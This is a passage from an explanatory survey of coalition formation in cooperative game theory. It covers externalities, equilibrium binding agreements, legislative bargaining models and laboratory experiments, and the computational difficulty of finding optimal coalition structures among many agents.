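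1. Players 1 and 2 then compete for player 3. Player 1 would earn 13 with player 3, but gets 9 anyway if player 2 wins, so player 1 will bid at most 13 − 9 = 4.
2. Player 2 will bid up to 14 − 9 = 5 and therefore wins with a bid of 4. Player 3 accepts because there is no pair to benefit from, and staying alone would bring nothing.
3. Player 2 keeps 14 − 4 = 10. So player 1 must offer player 2 at least 10 to form a coalition at the start.
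4. If players 1 and 2 do form a coalition, player 3 can stay out and get 9. Player 1 must therefore pay player 3 at least 9 to join.
5. The grand coalition would cost player 1 a total of 19 and leave 24 − 19 = 5. A pair with player 2 alone would leave only 12 − 10 = 2.
6. If player 1 signs up nobody, players 2 and 3 form a pair and player 1 gets 9.

Player 1 therefore stays out. The payoffs are 9, 10 and 4, which add up to 23 instead of 24. Splitting the missing unit equally would make all three better off, but player 3 accepts 4 only while players 1 and 2 aren't cooperating. Once those two cooperate, player 3 can get 9 by staying out.

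The grand coalition also fails to form in the other five orders of arrival. Players 2 and 3 pair up unless player 1 arrives last, in which case players 1 and 3 pair up and the total is only 22.

The result depends on the rule that talks end once the last player has signed. If talks could continue, players 2 and 3 could offer player 1 a payment of 9.5 to join them. They would keep 14.5 instead of 14, and player 1 would also gain. But players who expected this would bargain differently from the start.

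Maskin uses the example to explain why economists rarely use cooperative theory to make predictions. Characteristic functions exclude externalities, and the main solutions for partition functions assume that the grand coalition forms, although several coalitions usually exist side by side. He calls developing an approach that properly accounts for this "perhaps the most important open problem" in cooperative theory.

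*Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) responds to the address in which Maskin first presented his bidding procedure. Maskin had shown that, with three players, the grand coalition forms if coalitions never benefit outsiders. De Clippel and Serrano give a counterexample with four players and no externalities. All four could earn 120 together, but the procedure can end with two pairs, one earning 10 and the other 100.

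However, they also show that the loss in Maskin's example doesn't depend on his procedure. Suppose the players first choose their coalitions, and each coalition then divides its worth by a rule based on the Shapley value. The players would get 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in the grand coalition, and a pair would share its worth equally. If the players announce in turn which coalition they want, the first can say they will stay alone. The other two then do best by forming a pair, and the first player gets 9, more than anyone gets in the grand coalition.

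### Agreements that can break up

Ray and Vohra had already proposed a theory in 1997 that predicts several coalitions, so Maskin's claim that existing theory doesn't allow for them is too strong. Their theory, called *equilibrium binding agreements*, derives the outsiders' behaviour instead of assuming it. All the players start out negotiating together. A group can leave for good and may later split further, but it can't merge with anyone or recruit outsiders. Members of a coalition choose their actions together, and each coalition does the best it can given what the others do.

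Before a group leaves a coalition, it predicts which coalitions will remain once the splitting stops. We can work this out backwards from the structure in which everyone is alone, since that one can't split any further. The three-firm cartel stays together because, as before, a firm that left would end up with 9 instead of 12 once the other two separated.

In Maskin's game, a pair stays together because its members would get nothing apart. Any player who leaves the grand coalition can therefore expect 9, so keeping all three would take 27. They have only 24, so the grand coalition breaks into a pair and a single player. The theory doesn't predict which player stays out or how the pair divides its worth.

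With five firms, the reasoning takes more steps. Ray and Vohra prove that in markets like this one we can find the stable structures by assuming that each coalition shares its payoff equally among its members.

| Sizes of the coalitions | Profit per firm | Does the structure hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Yes, nobody can leave |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.9 in the pair, 5.8 alone | No, both partners get 4 if they separate |
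| 2, 2, 1 | 4.5 in a pair, 9 alone | Yes, leaving a pair leads to 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 in the trio, 9 alone | No, leaving the trio leads to 4 |
| 3, 2 | 5.3 in the trio, 8 in the pair | No, a firm that leaves the trio gets 9 |
| 4, 1 | 4 in the group of four, 16 alone | No, the four get 4.5 each as two pairs |
| 5 | 7.2 | No, a firm that leaves gets 9 |

If one firm leaves the cartel of five, the other four split into two pairs and no further splits follow. Total profit falls from 36 to 27. Ray and Vohra find that a cartel of all the firms also fails with six, seven or eight firms, but holds with four or fewer and with nine. It holds when a departure would set off so many further break-ups that no firm wants to leave.

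A similar pattern holds for public goods. In one example, each person's payoff is the money they keep plus the square root of the amount of the good produced. Everyone cooperates only if the number of people is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). In a group of three, two people produce the good and the third benefits without paying.

Ray and Vohra prove that in some games with three or more players, no binding agreement uses up every opportunity for mutual gain, even if we change the payoffs slightly. The problem doesn't arise in the same way with two players, because a player who leaves has no remaining coalition to benefit from. This result contradicts a common reading of Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who have all the relevant information and can make binding agreements will use up every such opportunity.

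The ban on mergers is the theory's main weakness. After player 1 leaves in Maskin's game, all three players could gain by reuniting, but the rules don't allow it. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this, but point out that allowing mergers wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could then object to the new agreement. The theory also assumes that deviators are optimistic, in that a group will leave if it would gain in at least one of the outcomes that could follow.

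### Nash bargaining with threats from coalitions

Equilibrium binding agreements often leave open how a coalition divides its worth. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, fill this gap with a version of Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they get if talks fail. Their *coalitional Nash solution* consists of the divisions x that maximise

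(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ)

among all divisions that no smaller coalition blocks. Here dᵢ is what player i gets without an agreement. Vohra and Ray first take the coalitions' threats as given and derive the formula from axioms:

- *Invariance*: measuring a player's utility in different units, or from a different zero point, doesn't change the outcome.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the solution did not choose doesn't change the choice.
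- *Continuity*: if a sequence of games approaches some game and their chosen divisions approach a division, the solution chooses that division in the limiting game.
- *Pareto optimality*: if there are only two options and one gives some players more and nobody less, the solution doesn't choose the other.
- *Expansion*: suppose the solution chooses x when the only options are x and y, and no coalition can block either. Then we can multiply each player's payoff by some number greater than 1, the same number in both options, so that the solution still chooses x although the threats haven't changed.
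- *Symmetry*: if coalitions have no threats and the players are interchangeable, the solution treats them alike.

Without symmetry, the players' gains can have different exponents, which represent bargaining power. The expansion axiom is the new one, and the result depends on it. It rules out solutions that subtract some average of a player's coalitional threats before dividing the rest. The solution always subtracts a player's individual fallback dᵢ, but a coalition's threat affects the division only if all its members would otherwise get too little. Vohra and Ray call the axiom natural and weak, but it is less obvious than the others because it concerns an unusual change, where payoffs grow and threats stay fixed.

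The next step is to decide which threats to leave are credible. Vohra and Ray require a coalition that breaks away to divide its own payoff by the same solution. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 0.8 together, all three players can earn 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. If players 1 and 2 left, they would get 0.4 each. They would therefore leave if all three players split the 1 equally, since each would get only a third. Raising one of them to 0.4 is enough to prevent this, because the other can't profitably leave alone. The solution therefore contains (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), whereas the core would require players 1 and 2 to get a total of at least 0.8.

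This restriction on threats is why an agreement can exist when the core is empty. In the earlier game, each pair earns 0.8 and all three players together earn 1. A pair that leaves must split its 0.8 equally, so a division is safe if at least two players get 0.4. The solution consists of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which are efficient because they distribute the whole 1.

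Vohra and Ray prove that this works in every superadditive game with transferable utility if the players' bargaining weights are the same in every coalition. With equal weights, we can construct a safe division as follows:

1. Find the coalition with the highest worth per member, and give each member that amount.
2. Do the same with the remaining players until everyone has a payoff.
3. Because the game is superadditive, the grand coalition can afford these payoffs. Give any surplus to anyone.

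No coalition T can then offer all its members more by splitting its worth equally. When the first coalition with a member of T formed in the construction, all of T was still available, so T's worth per member can't be higher than what that member received.

The third step relies on superadditivity. Vohra and Ray state a weaker condition, that the grand coalition earns at least as much as any two separate coalitions combined, but it isn't quite enough. If three players earn 1 each alone, pairs earn nothing and all three together earn 2, the condition holds, but the grand coalition can't pay every player 1. The theorem also needs transferable utility. Vohra and Ray use a version of the roommate problem to show that without it, every efficient division may be blocked by some pair.

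### The majority game again

In the majority game, a pair that takes the whole 1 would maximise the product of its members' payoffs by splitting it equally. To be safe from all three pairs, a division must therefore give at least two players 1/2. Only three divisions do so:

- (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- (1/2, 0, 1/2)
- (0, 1/2, 1/2)

The product of the payoffs is zero in each of the three divisions, so they tie for the maximum and together form the coalitional Nash solution. The three also form one of the game's stable sets. But Vohra and Ray look for the largest coalitions that can hold together, so formally the grand coalition forms and one of its members gets nothing, though the solution doesn't determine which one.

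Player 3's offer of 3/5 to player 2, which began the earlier bidding, isn't credible here, because the two would have to split their 1 equally once they formed a pair. The theory avoids the empty core by ruling out the offers that made it empty. An equal split is plausible if everyone follows the same sharing norm and knows that others do too. It is much less plausible if player 3 can sign a binding contract that gives player 2 the 3/5 and leaves player 3 with 2/5, which is better than nothing.

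### Which coalitions are viable

To include externalities, Vohra and Ray combine their solution with the backward reasoning of equilibrium binding agreements. A coalition structure is *viable* if each coalition can divide its payoff so that no subgroup leaves, given what would happen after a departure. The players start in the grand coalition and break up only as far as they must to reach a viable structure.

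A cartel whose firms have different costs shows how close the result can be. Suppose that the price is 23 minus total output, and that firms 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 1, 3 and 5 per unit. Together they could earn 121. If one firm leaves, the other two earn slightly more as a pair than apart, so they stay together. The firm that leaves would then get:

- 64 if it is firm 1
- 36 if it is firm 2
- 21.78 if it is firm 3

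The cartel would need 121.78 to keep all three firms but earns only 121, so it fails. But if the price is 10 minus output and the costs are 2, 3 and 4, the cartel holds and pays the firms 9, 4 and 3. A forecaster would need very accurate figures to tell such cases apart.

In Maskin's game, the theory predicts that two players form a pair and share equally, leaving the third alone. This answers part of his challenge, since two coalitions form and the theory gives their payoffs. But any of the three pairs could form, whereas his bidding procedure selects one pair for each order in which the players arrive.

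The theory also assumes that agreements are binding, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that the members of a departing group agree on what will happen next. As in the 1997 paper, coalitions can only break up into smaller ones. Vohra and Ray leave deviations that combine members of different coalitions to later research, and these are the deviations that made the majority game cycle.

### Players who look one step ahead

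*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* allows such combinations but assumes players don't look ahead. When a coalition forms, the players its members leave behind are each left on their own, as under gamma, and all other coalitions stay as they are.

Even then, a stable structure may not exist. In one version of the three-roommates example, each player would also rather be left out while the other two pair up than have all three be alone. Every pair still loses a member to the player outside it.

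The positive results are strongest when players care first about their own coalition and consider how the others are grouped only to break ties. If players also agree on which structures are best, and for any two of those structures some coalition in each prefers that structure to the other, then exactly one structure is stable. Some sequence of moves leads to it from any other structure.

Maskin's game doesn't meet the condition on preferences. A player who stays alone gets 9 if the others form a pair and 0 if they don't, and these are the best and worst results in the Shapley-based version. Short-sighted players would still keep that version's grand coalition, with payoffs of 7.5, 8 and 8.5, because each assumes that if it left, the other two would separate and it would get 0. But the other two would get nothing apart and 7, 6.5 or 6 each together, depending on the pair, so a player who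 expects them to reunite will leave to get 9.

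## Bargaining rules and what people do in experiments

In Maskin's public-good game, the result depended on who arrived first and when the talks ended. The *Nash programme* makes such rules part of the theory. A theorist describes a game of offers and replies and works out what each player would choose at each step, rather than defining a solution directly. *Fifty years of the Nash program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2005) traces the programme to a 1953 paper by John Nash and describes it as a bridge between cooperative and non-cooperative game theory. The programme includes two procedures described earlier, Perry and Reny's, which leads to the core, and Hart and Mas-Colell's, which leads to the Shapley value.

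A bargaining game designed to select core divisions may not do so. In 1994, Roger Lagunoff designed a game to preserve an existing division exactly when it is in the core. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) gives a counterexample with three players who start with 1, 4 and 1. Players 1 and 3 could get 2 each as a pair, so they can block this division, but the game can still preserve it.

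In Lagunoff's game, the players take turns naming a coalition and a division. A coalition forms only if all its members name the same one, and anyone outside it ends up alone, which in this example means getting nothing. If player 1 names the pair with player 3, player 2 can tempt player 3 with another pair that gives each of them 3. Player 1 would then get nothing, so player 1 leaves the blocked division in place. Platt concludes that a game of this kind yields exactly the core only if outsiders can't interfere with a proposed coalition or aren't worse off when it leaves.

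### Dividing a budget by majority vote

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the best-known model of this type in 1989. Three legislators divide a budget of 1. A lottery with equal chances picks one of them to propose a division, which passes if two of the three vote for it. If it fails, the lottery picks a proposer again. With no cost of waiting, we can solve the game in three steps:

1. Before the lottery, all three are in the same position, so each can expect 1/3.
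2. Legislators who vote a proposal down return to that position, so they will accept 1/3 but nothing less.
3. The proposer needs only one other vote. The proposer therefore pays one partner 1/3, keeps 2/3 and gives the third legislator nothing.

Each legislator has a 1/3 chance of proposing and getting 2/3, and a 1/3 chance of being the partner and getting 1/3. This averages to 1/3, which is consistent with the first step.

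This is the majority game again, which has no core. It has a definite outcome here because only one player can make an offer at a time. The excluded legislator would offer the partner more than 1/3, but cannot do so before the vote.

If a payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff now, a partner accepts δ/3. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) gives the formula for n members and any voting rule. If a proposal needs q votes, the proposer offers δ/n to each of q − 1 partners and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n. In a committee of 101 with majority rule and patient members, the proposer keeps slightly more than half and 50 partners get about 0.01 each.

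These answers assume *stationary* strategies, meaning that players respond only to the current situation, not to earlier moves. Without this assumption, players can punish each other for past offers, and almost any division can be an equilibrium if the committee is large enough and its members are patient enough. The sharp prediction therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the bargaining rules.

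### Changing one rule

The table shows what very patient legislators would get under different rules. The first column of numbers is for the legislator whose proposal passes.

| Rule | Proposer | Partner | Third legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, random proposer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Majority, whoever refuses proposes next | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Majority, fixed order of proposers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
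| Majority, random proposer, amendments allowed | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 |
| Unanimity, random proposer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under unanimity, the proposer must pay 1/3 to both of the others, so nothing is left of the proposer's advantage.

If the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, a partner can become the proposer by refusing. Ray and Vohra show that under this rule the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) and the partner gets δ/(1 + δ), so both shares approach 1/2 as the loss from waiting approaches zero.

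A fixed order of proposers gives the most extreme result. Suppose legislators 1, 2 and 3 propose in turn, and delay makes the budget worth at least slightly less to them. The legislator due to propose next would demand a large share, so each proposer seeks the other legislator's vote and the next in line gets nothing. Legislator 3 knows that if legislator 1's proposal fails, legislator 2 will propose and legislator 3 will be next in line. Legislator 3 therefore has nothing to gain by refusing, so legislator 1 can keep the whole budget.

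Amendments reduce the proposer's share and can delay agreement. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, study a simplified form of amendment in which a lottery picks one of the other legislators after each proposal. That legislator either endorses the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or replaces it with a new one. With three very patient legislators, we can calculate that having your own proposal under discussion is worth 3/7 of the total on average. A legislator will therefore endorse someone else's proposal only for a share of at least 3/7. Offering 3/7 to both of the others would leave the proposer only 1/7, so the proposer offers it to one of them and keeps 4/7. Half the time, the lottery picks the legislator who was offered nothing, and that legislator replaces the proposal.

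Britz and Gersbach find that when legislatures allow amendments, larger ones take longer to agree and share less equally. The loss from delay can be so large that, before knowing who will propose, all members would expect to do better under a rule that bans amendments. A legislator who would prefer to amend a proposal may still vote for it to end the talks. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that such a legislator would vote against it, and so predicted shorter delays and more equal shares.

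Other procedures lead to stranger predictions. In Gersbach and Pachl (2006), *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, three players take turns proposing a division, then choose one of the three proposals by majority vote. In every equilibrium that survives their refinement, the first player proposes giving the whole cake to the second, and the second proposes giving it all to the first.

### Who gets left out

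In Baron and Ferejohn's model, legislators divide a fixed sum. In 1993 Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta extended this approach to characteristic functions. In their model, the first player to refuse an offer makes the next one. In 1996 Akira Okada studied a model in which proposers are chosen at random. In both the 1993 and 1996 models, the members of a coalition leave the talks for good once they agree, and the others continue bargaining.

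According to Ray and Vohra, patient players form the grand coalition immediately, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per head. The converse also holds in both models, so the grand coalition can form immediately when this condition is met.

Suppose each pair of players earns 1 and all three together earn 1.2. A pair then earns 0.5 per player, and the grand coalition earns 0.4 per player. The next table shows what a patient proposer would keep in each case.

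| Who proposes after a refusal | Proposer keeps in a pair | Proposer keeps if all three join |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever refused | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| A random player | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1.2 − 0.67 = 0.53 |

Under both rules the proposer chooses a pair, and 0.2 is lost. The third player would add value, but less than the share the proposer would have to give them. If the proposer could keep everything, they would form the grand coalition because it has the highest total, and the outcome would be very unequal but efficient.

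This problem can arise even in a game with a core. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 0.8 together, all three earn 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. The division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is in the core. But if all three expected equal shares of 1/3 in the grand coalition, player 1 could offer player 2 the same 1/3 to form a pair and keep almost 0.47 of their 0.8. So the grand coalition is not guaranteed to form at once regardless of who proposes first.

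Players can also delay an agreement on purpose. When the player who refuses an offer gets to propose next, a proposer may make an unacceptable offer so that a particular opponent refuses it and makes the next offer. This can't happen when a lottery always picks the proposer.

Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, add externalities, so a proposal must state how the members will divide what their coalition earns for each way the other players may form coalitions. They prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists, though proposers may have to choose at random between coalitions.

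If the players are identical and patient, and there are no ties, a simple procedure gives the coalitions that form without delay. The first proposer chooses the coalition size that will give its members the most per head once all later coalitions have formed. The next proposer does the same with the remaining players, and so on.

With six firms in the earlier cartel's market, where the price is 12 minus total output, the first firm stays out and earns 16. The other five form a cartel that also earns 16, or 3.2 each. They stay together because if another firm stayed out, the remaining four would compete too, and every firm would earn about 2.9. With only three firms, the first proposer includes everyone and the cartel holds, as before.

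### What renegotiation repairs

In all these models, coalitions never reopen an agreement. This is why 0.2 is lost when a pair earns 1 together and all three players would earn 1.2 together. With renegotiation, a pair still forms first, but it can then admit the third player, and all three can share the extra 0.2. The pair no longer risks losing its place, because nobody can cancel its contract without its members' consent. The three players might end up with 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, for example.

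Kyle Hyndman and Ray proved in 2007 that this works much more generally in games without externalities. According to Ray and Vohra, bargaining eventually settles on an efficient outcome if there are finitely many possible situations, players don't choose at random, and each player prefers others to gain when that player loses nothing. Suppose four players earn 3 together, and two separate pairs earn 1 each. Without the last condition, the pairs can form and never merge, because everyone who refuses an offer demands the whole additional gain.

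The result concerns only the final outcome. While the players are still in smaller coalitions, they earn less than they could together, and renegotiation doesn't recover that loss.

With externalities, renegotiation may not lead to an efficient outcome at all. Ray and Vohra describe a partnership that has gone bad:

| Who are partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
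| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 are partners. All three players would gain at first if the partnership ended, but players 2 and 3 would then become partners and leave player 1 with nothing. A patient player 1 therefore refuses to separate, and the bad partnership lasts. An enforceable promise by players 2 and 3 not to team up would solve the problem, as would a large enough payment to player 1 in advance.

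However, such payments can create a different problem. Suppose any two partners get 5 each and leave the third player with nothing, while everyone gets 6 if nobody has a partner. Nobody would want a partnership without payments, but with them, two players can form one just to make the third pay them to dissolve it, and then do it again. Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2005 that if a lottery picks proposers, players with stationary strategies never settle on the efficient outcome in this game.

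Players who don't use up-front payments can avoid such traps if the grand coalition can always give everyone at least what they get under any other arrangement. Stationary bargaining then eventually becomes efficient. In the failed partnership, all three players would have to sign an agreement to work separately, and nobody could later leave it without the others' consent.

### Theories that depend less on the protocol

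A *protocol* is the set of rules for who may propose a coalition, who must answer, and whether agreements can be reopened. Predictions change so much with the protocol that theorists have looked for more general approaches.

Ray and Vohra's *equilibrium process of coalition formation* covers blocking and bargaining in one model. At each date, a protocol gives some coalition the chance to move, perhaps with partners. In equilibrium, a move must leave its participants at least as well off as they would be if they refused, given what everyone expects to happen later. The coalition that moves must also have no other feasible move that all its members prefer.

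The model can predict that no arrangement lasts. Suppose agreements expire after one period, and three players get the following payoffs per period:

- 12 each if all three cooperate
- 16 for a player who stays out, and 7 for each of the other two, if two cooperate
- 6 each if everyone is alone

Ray and Vohra assume that when everyone is alone, the three get the first chance to reunite. If a player leaves the grand coalition, one of the other two then ends their partnership so that all three can reunite. The player who left gets 16 and then 6, a total of 22, compared with 24 for staying, so patient players stay.

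If the payoff for staying out is 19 instead of 16, leaving brings 25 and the grand coalition breaks up. The players then repeat a cycle forever in which one leaves, the other two separate, and all three reunite. Each averages about 9.7 per period, compared with 12 under permanent cooperation. This approach avoids the overly optimistic forecasts that some farsighted stable sets rely on, but it is a framework for comparing protocols, and the modeler must still choose one.

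Ismail's cooperative equilibrium system, described earlier, doesn't specify a sequence of offers. When players can observe all earlier moves, his proof that a solution always exists also gives a method for calculating one.

His example with four firms shows how sensitive the outcome can be to payoffs that nobody receives. Originally, Firm 2 allies with Firm 1 and gets 40, because it would get nothing if Firm 1 entered the other market. If Firm 2 would get 50 in that case, the threat no longer works, so Firm 1 enters the other market and Firm 2 allies with Firm 3 instead. This sensitivity is reasonable because alternatives matter in bargaining. But the example leaves out bargaining over shares, since allied firms maximise their total profit and each keeps what the market gives it.

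Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, also leaves the protocol open and studies agreements that can contain other agreements. For example, countries might link their carbon markets into regional markets and then link those into a global one. Everyone in a new agreement must consent to it, and ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it. The members share the gain from each new agreement, measured against the situation without it.

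Heitzig proves that if bargaining ever reaches an agreement that includes everyone, that agreement lasts, however patient the players are. Heitzig also proves that the players will reach such an agreement if they are impatient enough, if each of them prefers every version of the grand coalition to every alternative, or if there are only three of them (with a technical condition about ties if one member can end an agreement alone). In other cases, coalitions might form and dissolve forever. In one example with four players, two pairs form and dissolve in turn, but this works only under an earlier definition of a worthwhile move. Under the current definition, such a cycle can't follow a fixed schedule, but it remains open whether a random one can occur.

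Patience makes the question harder because patient players lose less by holding out for a better deal. Heitzig notes that automated negotiators would have the same effect because they need only seconds per round.

In the model, a member can't withdraw while the others keep cooperating under the same agreement. In the market with six firms, the outsider earns 16 because the other five cooperate without it. The theorem that a grand coalition lasts therefore doesn't cover this kind of free-riding.

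### Free bargaining in the laboratory

John Nash also helped run one of the first experiments on coalitions. In *Some Experimental n-Person Games* (1954), Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering reported on games with four, five and seven players. The players sat around a table and bargained freely while an umpire recorded their agreements.

Most coalitions started as pairs, and larger ones grew out of them. The first partners usually split their earnings equally but tried to give later members less. The pair with the highest worth was the most likely to form, even when other coalitions offered its members a greater advantage. Players kept their informal agreements without enforcement.

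Some influences had nothing to do with the characteristic function. Talkative players got into coalitions more often, and it helped to speak up first. With seven players, people formed coalitions with their neighbours at the table. The study was small, and because the players negotiated freely, researchers can't separate the effects of personality, seating and payoffs. But it was early evidence that a theory based only on the worth of coalitions may miss much of what determines who joins whom.

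### Laboratory tests of Baron and Ferejohn's model

Later experiments restricted how people could bargain, so that researchers could compare the results with exact predictions. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had committees of five divide money by majority vote, either with or without amendments. Under both rules, proposers got more than their partners, as predicted. Without amendments, the most common coalition was a bare majority of three. When amendments were allowed, delays were longer, shares were more equal, and coalitions of more than three were frequent.

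*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that proposers under both rules took a much smaller share than the model predicts, even after playing many times. Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa found in 2017 that about 90% of votes matched the rule of accepting any share at least as large as what the voter could expect from further bargaining. So the model seems to describe voters better than proposers, although proposers may offer more than predicted just because they can't be sure how people will vote.

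Another experiment compared two protocols in committees of five, where waiting did not reduce anyone's payoff. When everyone has one vote, the theory predicts that the proposer gets 60% under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. Under a rule where members state in turn how much they want, it predicts that each member of a majority of three gets a third. The first mover took more than the others under both rules, and the advantage was larger under Baron and Ferejohn's. When one member had three times as many votes as each of the others, the two protocols again produced much more similar results than the theory predicts. People therefore seem less sensitive to the protocol than the players in the models are.

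The voting rule had a clearer effect. In 2013 Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in committees of three:

| | Prediction for patient players | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Two members share the money at once | Mostly coalitions of two |
| Unanimity | All three share equally at once | All three shared, but agreement took longer than under majority rule |

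Under unanimity, proposers still got more than the others, but less than the model predicted. Delay matters when choosing a voting rule, because requiring everyone's consent protects minorities but also lets any member hold up the agreement.

John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter found in 2010 that committees of three took longer to agree if one member had a veto, especially when delay reduced payoffs only a little. Proposers with a veto received larger shares than other proposers, but again smaller than predicted.

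### What happens when people can talk

In stationary equilibrium, conversation before a proposal should make no difference, because everyone already knows what the others can expect. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman tested this in 2014 with five-person committees that decided by majority rule. Before the formal proposal, members could send free-form messages to anyone in the group.

The messages brought the results closer to the model. Delays almost disappeared, most successful proposals paid only a bare majority, and proposers kept significantly more. Members competed in private messages by telling the proposer how little they would accept, so the proposer could choose the cheapest partners. A later experiment with committees of three confirmed this.

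By contrast, Agranov and Tergiman found in 2019 that under unanimity, messages made the shares more equal and reduced delays. Most messages were public, and people discussed fairness. They had no reason to compete for a place in the coalition, because the proposal needed everyone's vote. These experiments suggest that people are not consistently selfish or fair when they bargain in groups, and that the voting rule affects whether they undercut each other or talk about equality.

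### Do partnerships last?

A Baron–Ferejohn experiment ends when a committee agrees, so it doesn't show whether people would keep the same partners. In *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012), Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten had groups of three play the same bargaining game many times. A player formed a coalition by accepting another player as their agent, and the final agent decided how to divide the coalition's earnings.

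This procedure often led to efficient coalitions, although the agent could keep most of the money in any round. In single rounds, strong players often divided the money approximately according to the Shapley value or the nucleolus. But over all rounds, the differences between players were small, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of the groups.

Repetition probably explains much of this equality. Players tended to stop accepting selfish agents and to reward generous ones, so even a strong player had a reason to share. The partnership lasted because people remembered how their partners had behaved. The stationary strategies in most bargaining models rule out this kind of memory.

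## The cost of computing coalitions

The experiments described so far involved at most seven people, who could in principle consider all 127 possible coalitions. This quickly becomes impossible in larger groups, because each extra player roughly doubles the number of coalitions. The number of coalition structures grows even faster.

| Players | Coalitions | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
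| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | 4,638,590,332,229,999,353 |

A computer that checked a billion coalition structures per second would need about 14 hours for 20 players and 147 years for 25.

Some calculations about coalitions are much harder than others. Someone may want to find the coalition structure with the highest total worth, test whether a particular division is stable, or compute a fair division. However, Airiau (2013) points out in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* that selfish agents can't choose coalitions first and discuss shares later, because an agent won't join a coalition if another one would pay it more.

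### Finding the best coalition structure

In a superadditive game, finding the coalition structure that earns the most is trivial, because none earns more than the grand coalition. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) lists reasons why a game may not be superadditive. Large coalitions may have high communication overhead, face antitrust penalties or take too long to work out a joint plan.

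Suppose a program searches for the best coalition structure with no information about the coalitions' values except that none is negative. Before it can guarantee anything about the best structure it has found, it must check every coalition at least once, because an unchecked coalition could be worth any amount. The quickest way to do this is to examine the grand coalition and every split of the players into two groups. With n players, that makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures, or 16,777,216 for 25 players.

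The best of these is worth at least 1/n of the optimum. No structure has more than n coalitions, so the optimum is at most n times the value of the most valuable coalition, which the program has examined. For 25 players the guarantee is only 4% of the optimum, and the result can be that bad. If each player is worth 1 alone and all larger coalitions are worth nothing, the optimum is 25, but no split into two groups is worth more than 1. Examining one more structure, in which everyone is alone, improves the guarantee from 1/25 to 1/13.

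An exact algorithm has to do better than this without examining every structure. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, do so by sorting the structures according to the sizes of their coalitions. Suppose that four players have these values:

- Single players: 3, 2, 2 and 1
- Pairs: 9 and 6, 7 and 5, 5 and 4 (each pair next to the pair that the other two players would form)
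- Trios: 10, 8, 7 and 7
- All four: 11

| Coalition sizes | Number of structures | Average worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

The algorithm can calculate both columns on the right without examining any structures. The average is the sum of the average worths for each coalition size, and the upper limit assumes that every coalition is worth as much as the best one of its size. Structures with two pairs average 12, so at least one of them is worth 12 or more, and the algorithm can discard the first and last rows. It then searches the row with the highest limit and finds a structure worth 9 + 6 = 15. No other row can exceed 15, so the search ends after examining 3 of the 15 structures.

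In tests with 27 players, this algorithm took 0.175% of the time that the fastest earlier exact algorithm needed. But it still has to read the worth of every coalition. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for exact algorithms at around 30 players.

The program SALDAE handles thousands of players by giving up any guarantee about the quality of its answers. It repeatedly splits or merges coalitions and continues from the most valuable structure it has just generated. When it finds a new best structure, it also tries the structures that lie between the old best and the new one. It compared well with other programs on nine types of test problem, but nobody knows how far its answers are from the optimum in a large game. If we know nothing about the coalitions' values, a guarantee for 1,000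 players would require examining 2⁹⁹⁹ structures, a number with 301 digits.

Agents can also share the work. If each of 25 agents calculated the worth of every coalition it belongs to, they would make about 419 million calculations for 33.6 million coalitions. The method in *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) removes this duplication without any messages between agents. For example, if five agents are arranged in a circle, each calculates the worth of the pairs it forms with the next two agents. This covers all ten pairs exactly once, and no agent works on a coalition it doesn't belong to. The same method works for larger coalitions, with an extra rule for patterns that repeat partway around the circle.

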